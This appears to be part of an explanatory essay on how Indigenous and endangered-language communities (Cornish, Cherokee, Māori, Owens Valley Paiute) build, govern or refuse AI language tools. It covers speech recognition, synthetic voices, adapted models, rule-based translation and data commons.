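The ban on training is broader than the ban on use because it covers all AI. A volunteer who wanted to build a Cornish speech recogniser for deaf learners, for example, couldn't train it on the society's recordings, even though it wouldn't compose anything. Cornwall Council's draft *Cornish Language Strategy 2026-2036* aims for anyone to be able to get the software and tools they need in Cornish. A spelling checker or a better dictionary would help meet that goal without generative AI, and people already search the online dictionary about a million times a year. Some other tools would be harder to build without the society's data.

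Refusing does little to change the values of existing chatbots, which have already learned some Cornish from books and websites. If the most careful speakers also decline to rate answers, a developer who wants Cornish ratings will get them from hobbyists and from learners who like chatbots. The model's Cornish could then reflect the community even less.

The signatories could reply that a better Cornish chatbot would attract more learners, and that the company would advertise their help as the community's approval. Which side is right depends largely on whether learners would follow the society's advice. If most would use a chatbot anyway, the society's absence from the ratings is a real loss. But refusing probably protects learners better than a slightly improved model would if a warning from a respected society would deter many of them.

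The directory may be the most useful part of the policy. It would point learners to sources that no chatbot has influenced, and these sources will become harder to identify as people post more AI-generated Cornish. But it would also show anyone collecting training data where to find the best Cornish.

Some Cornish teachers have chosen to use chatbots instead. In 2025, twelve teachers and learners held nine workshops on teaching the language, looking for alternatives to traditional lessons based on grammar and translation. They used several chatbots to help develop lessons with more real communication, then shared classroom materials and tips for using chatbots. A teacher can ask a chatbot in English for a classroom game and write the Cornish herself, so this needn't expose learners to a chatbot's Cornish. But it gives the teachers no say in how the chatbot answers other people.

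The letter's signatories write that they "will not trust" people who work with generative AI. Cornish has few fluent teachers, so a lasting split between the two groups could do more damage than either group's decision about chatbots. Neither a workshop of twelve nor a letter with 52 signatures shows what most speakers think.

Opinion among the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina is slightly better documented. For *Should AI be used with the Cherokee language?*, Davin, Dornburg and Francis (2026) surveyed 91 people at a community celebration, including elders, speakers and learners. Opposition to using generative AI to teach Cherokee outweighed support by four to one. The environmental impact of data centres was the most common written concern, as it might well be in Cornwall. One person called it rude to use AI "when real, human speakers exist", a reason that wouldn't apply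 in the same way to a dormant language. Another thought that if the tribe did use AI, it should train its own model and run it on its own servers.

### Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media began building a speech recogniser in 2016 with an unusual advantage, an archive of Māori radio programmes it had been recording since 1990. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told WHYY's *How some endangered language speakers get creative with AI for preservation efforts* that Te Hiku taught its own people to label the recordings, taking the cultural context into account. It also gathered new recordings from fluent speakers, according to IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence*.

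*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes the work from inside Te Hiku. Language specialists transcribe and check each recording before anyone trains a model on it, and they can remove offensive material and keep restricted knowledge out. The training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, and the word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the correct transcript) fell from 27 to 10 per cent.

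The usually quoted figure is 92 per cent accuracy, which appears in Lee's article *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* on the website of NVIDIA, whose software Te Hiku used. A 10 per cent error rate would suggest about 90 per cent accuracy, and the small difference may come from a different version of the model or a different test. IEEE Spectrum (May 2026) reports 82 per cent accuracy for bilingual speech.

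Te Hiku doesn't rely on these numbers alone to decide whether a model is ready. One version tended to lose the second speaker's words in an interview, so the team trained a new version on recordings that switched between speakers. The error rate fell, but the language specialists noticed that the new version had trouble with a northern pronunciation. Many native speakers in the north say *hakarongo* but spell it *whakarongo*, and earlier versions had spelled such words correctly. The new one sometimes dropped the *w* and split the word in two, turning *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which is gibberish.

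Te Hiku is accountable to the five tribes of the far north, so it held back the model, which no longer handled their speech properly. The same version also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can begin a sentence, but the specialists wouldn't have delayed the release for that because either word could be grammatical.

An average can hide this problem. Suppose a new version corrects three mistakes in every hundred words and introduces one. The error rate falls by two percentage points, even if every new mistake is in a word that northern speakers pronounce differently.

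The team suspected the cause was the 930 hours of English recordings it had added, in which the sound *h* goes with the letter *h*. It then added about 90 hours of Māori speech with plenty of regional variation and over 500 hours of artificial recordings that switched between languages. This fixed the problem, and the error rate fell again.

Jones told WHYY about a similar mistake in translation. He typed a Māori sentence meaning "Men and women hold on to the land" into a popular translation tool, which returned "white man, white woman, keep the land". Most of the words are right, so a test that counts matching words might give the translation a decent score, even though it changes who keeps the land. Jones told Scoop (2024) that developers should measure their tools against Māori standards instead of one benchmark for all languages.

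At Te Hiku, people who know the language and answer to its speakers decide which mistakes matter, and they can stop a release. Raters of chatbot answers normally have less power than that. But to govern a chatbot this way, Te Hiku's specialists would have to review its refusals, condolences and historical accounts as well as its spelling.

A smaller community could copy the review more easily than the training. Each review involves two or three language specialists and three or four engineers. A group of thirty Livonian speakers could perhaps provide the specialists, but it couldn't provide 5,000 hours of recordings.

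### A voice for Waikato-Maniapoto

A synthetic voice needs much less data. Te Hiku had already made one for te reo Māori, but it has a distinctly northern accent, according to the University of Waikato's *A new reo Māori AI Voice*. Te Taka Keegan and his student Kingsley Eng wanted a voice that young people in Waikato and Maniapoto would recognise as their own.

IEEE Spectrum reports how they made it. Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher, first read passages from books, which gave them four and a half hours of speech. She then read sentences and rare words that Keegan's brother Peter, a Māori linguistics expert, had chosen. After cleaning the recordings, they had 7 hours and 45 minutes of speech, compared with the hundreds of hours developers typically want.

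Eng got better results by training the model on phonetic transcriptions of the text than by training it on plain letters. This matters in Māori because vowel length can change a word's meaning. *Keke* is a cake, *kēkē* is an armpit and *kekē* means to creak. The finished voice had a word error rate of 6.78 per cent. When 68 fluent speakers, some of them Katipa's relatives, tried to tell it from a human voice, they were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

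Under ordinary intellectual property rules, the voice belongs to Katipa. Keegan says that from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective, because her ancestors handed it down and she protects it for her grandchildren. He hasn't released the model publicly. He is discussing guardianship of the model with the three tribes she belongs to (Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa), and thinks the tribes should be its guardians instead of the university.

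The project still depended on companies. According to the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025), Google offered Keegan money with no restrictions, and the gift helped to pay Eng and the language experts. Catalyst IT donated a year of hosting and computing power. The tribes may have to pay for these themselves later, though the software they chose can also run offline on a single computer.

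As guardians of the voice, the tribes control how a machine sounds, but somebody else may decide what it says. If a foreign company connected the voice to its chatbot, a child in Waikato might trust the answers more because the accent is familiar. The tribes' power to decide who may use the voice, and for what, therefore probably matters more to the question of values than the voice's accuracy.

In the longer term, Keegan wants each tribe, such as Maniapoto or Tūhoe, to own a language model trained on its people's speech. He told Te Ao Māori News that Māori language and knowledge were "too important to hand over". But eight hours of speech is far too little to train a language model, so a tribe would almost certainly have to start from one that a foreign company had trained.

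### Adapting a foreign model

Researchers at the University of Waikato have tried this, and *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development* describes their results. They could not afford to train a large model from scratch. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 on 16,000 specialised chips, which alone would cost at least $400 million at $25,000 to $30,000 each. The researchers instead used existing models and ran most of their experiments on ordinary graphics cards on the university's Hamilton campus, which kept the data in New Zealand.

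The team adapting Llama 2 to answer questions in Māori needed sample requests and answers, but no good Māori collection existed. They used Google Translate to translate roughly the first 30 per cent of Alpaca, an English collection whose answers were written by an OpenAI model. A native speaker said such translations tended to be poor. The team also used machine-translated Wikipedia paragraphs about Māori gods and tribes, some pairs of English and Māori sentences, and university theses in Māori. They turned the theses into sample conversations by treating one sentence as a request and the next as its answer.

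They then asked the adapted model about Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. It replied in Māori that the treaty was a covenant made in 1840 by the governments of *Inia* and *Ahia* (India and Asia) to settle Māori authority in the country. The date is right and the sentence reads like official history, but both parties are wrong, and Māori appear only as people whose authority others are settling. One answer can't show that the model had a consistent attitude to Māori, and it was probably just putting likely words together. But it does show that a model can run on a computer in Hamilton and reply in Māori without naming Māori as a party to their own treaty.

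Other answers failed more obviously. When the researchers asked what schools were good for, the model began a sentence and then kept repeating the word *momo* ("type"). It answered in English when asked about the sky father Ranginui.

The researchers later tried retrieval-augmented generation, leaving the models unchanged and giving them passages from a Māori document to read before each question. The results varied widely. When asked about the purpose of a *korowai*, a cloak worn for warmth and as a sign of prestige, Llama 3.1 answered "chocolate". NeMo, a model from Mistral and NVIDIA, gave reasonable answers to questions about the same document.

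The closing summary gives percentages for some of these results, including errors in 38 per cent of answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 82 per cent accuracy for NeMo. The body of the report has no test of that version of Llama 2 and only a few answers from NeMo, so the sample answers are better evidence than the percentages. Those answers come from models that are now old, and newer ones would very probably write better Māori.

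Improving a model's Māori wouldn't settle whose values it has. The Alpaca answers carry over an OpenAI model's standard for a helpful reply, just as the Livonian project's translated samples carry over the standard of their source. Retrieval can supply a Māori account of the treaty, but the company that trained the model has still shaped how the model presents that account and what it refuses to discuss. A tribe would need to add its own judgments about what makes a good answer, which the Waikato researchers didn't try.

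They built one tool that could help limit the spread of machine-written text. It classifies Māori sentences as human-written or machine-translated, and was right about 98 per cent of the time, though it tended to label short sentences as translations. The test may have been too easy because the translated examples came from Alpaca and the human-written ones from a different collection, so the tool could have learned to tell them apart by subject. In the published examples, the human sentence is a formal greeting and the translated one is about an algorithm.

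### A translator that keeps the model out of Paiute

Owens Valley Paiute is a critically endangered language of eastern California, with almost no text to train a model on. Jared Coleman grew up knowing a few words of it and began to learn it after finding an archive that included recordings of an ancestor. *LLM-Assisted Rule Based Machine Translation for Low/No-Resource Languages* (Coleman, Krishnamachari and colleagues, 2024) describes a translator in which an OpenAI model handles only English, while rules written by people produce all the Paiute.

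If a learner types "My brother and I went hiking", the translator works like this:

1. The language model breaks the English into very simple sentences, each with a subject, a verb and sometimes an object. It produces "Brother went. I went."
2. An ordinary program looks up the words and applies the grammar rules. It has no word for "brother", so it leaves the English in brackets and writes *mia-ku [brother]-uu. nüü mia-ku.*
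3. The program turns the Paiute back into labelled English parts, and the language model makes a normal sentence from them. The learner reads "The brother went. I went."

The learner can see from the last step that the translation leaves out the hiking. Loyola Marymount University's *Revitalizing Critically Endangered Languages via Large Language Models* gives another of Coleman's examples. If asked to translate "The dog is running and jumping", the system might reply that it can't translate that exactly, but can say "The dog is running. The dog is jumping." Coleman wants translations to be accurate even if they are incomplete.

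The rules prevent many grammatical mistakes. A Paiute subject noun ends in *-ii* if the thing is near the speaker and *-uu* if it is far away. Objects have similar endings, and the verb needs a prefix to match. As a user builds a sentence, the program removes any choice that would break these rules, such as an object for the verb "sleep".

Coleman and colleagues tested the last step on 100 random Paiute sentences, and the model put 98 of them into English correctly. Many of the sentences were nonsense, such as one about a river that is going to cook a mountain, so the model couldn't succeed by guessing what people usually say. But the researchers assumed the Paiute rules were correct, so the test doesn't show whether a fluent speaker would find the sentences natural.

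They also tried translating 125 English sentences and used another program to score how much of the meaning each translation kept. The simplest sentences scored 0.94 on average and the most complex 0.83, while unrelated sentences score about 0.57. A cheaper OpenAI model did about as well as GPT-4, and translating the whole set with it cost nine cents, which a small tribe could easily afford.

The trade-off is a vocabulary that fits on one page and a model that discards adjectives, adverbs and most of the detail in a sentence. Translations into English also lose some of the Paiute's meaning. One sentence becomes "the jackrabbit is eating the worm", though the Paiute endings also indicate that the worm is here and the jackrabbit isn't. When translating into Paiute, the system has to choose an ending for "brother" even though the English doesn't indicate whether he is nearby.

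The people who write the rules and the word list decide what counts as correct Paiute, and no rater or reward model can change that. The same people can also keep a ceremonial word out of the translations by leaving it off the list, whereas a chatbot that has learned the word from an old book might use it. The language model still has some influence, because simplifying a sentence can remove part of its meaning, as when the model kept "going" in the example but dropped "hiking".

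But the translator raises few questions about values, mainly because it can say little that involves them. It can't compose a blessing, comfort a mourner or explain how the Paiute lost their land, and values matter most in requests like these. These limits are a small drawback for a beginner who wants to say that a dog is running.

Some people in the community want tools like this. *Community Voices on Digital Tools for Owens Valley Paiute* (Coleman, 2025) reports a two-week online survey of 36 community members and affiliates, most of them beginners. They were enthusiastic about language games, translation tools and help with building sentences, and they stressed privacy, cultural oversight and community control. This is compatible with the Cherokee survey, because a sentence builder is very different from a general chatbot, and people who dislike digital tools may not have answered an online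 survey about them.

### The data commons that UNESCO discussed

Te Hiku spent decades building its archive, and Coleman is both a computer scientist and a member of his tribe. Most communities have neither advantage. On 22 September 2026, UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research group that works on data governance, held a meeting in New York about how to help more of them. The GovLab (2026) announced it as a 90-minute working lunch for about 15 to 20 Indigenous data experts and partners.

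One proposal is the data commons. The Living Library's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* defines this as a shared framework in which communities decide together how others may use their data, and the benefits return to them. For example, several villages that speak the same language could pool their recordings, let schools use them for free and charge companies. The Living Library also calls data commons a "middle path" towards self-determination.

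Other organisations want language data to be more open than this. In the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, a group of organisations commits to collecting data with consent and making non-proprietary data "open to every builder". That would suit a farmer who needs advice in a language with millions of speakers much better than it would suit Te Hiku or the Cornish society, which both want to refuse some builders.

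The meeting created no binding rules. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), which summarises the conclusions UNESCO published in October, points out that communities still have less money, technical skill and bargaining power than the companies they deal with. It also notes that a technology company took part alongside the communities that are supposed to set the terms.

The organisers are offering a six-month incubator programme of training and mentoring. It ends with the teams presenting proposals to possible funders, so they may finish without the money to carry out their plans. About 180 Indigenous-led teams from more than 50 countries applied for five or six places.

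A commons, as these organisations define it, would govern recordings and texts, not the preferences that shape a model's answers. In return for access, its members could ask for control over the model's raters, refusals and releases. They would first have to agree on who makes those decisions.
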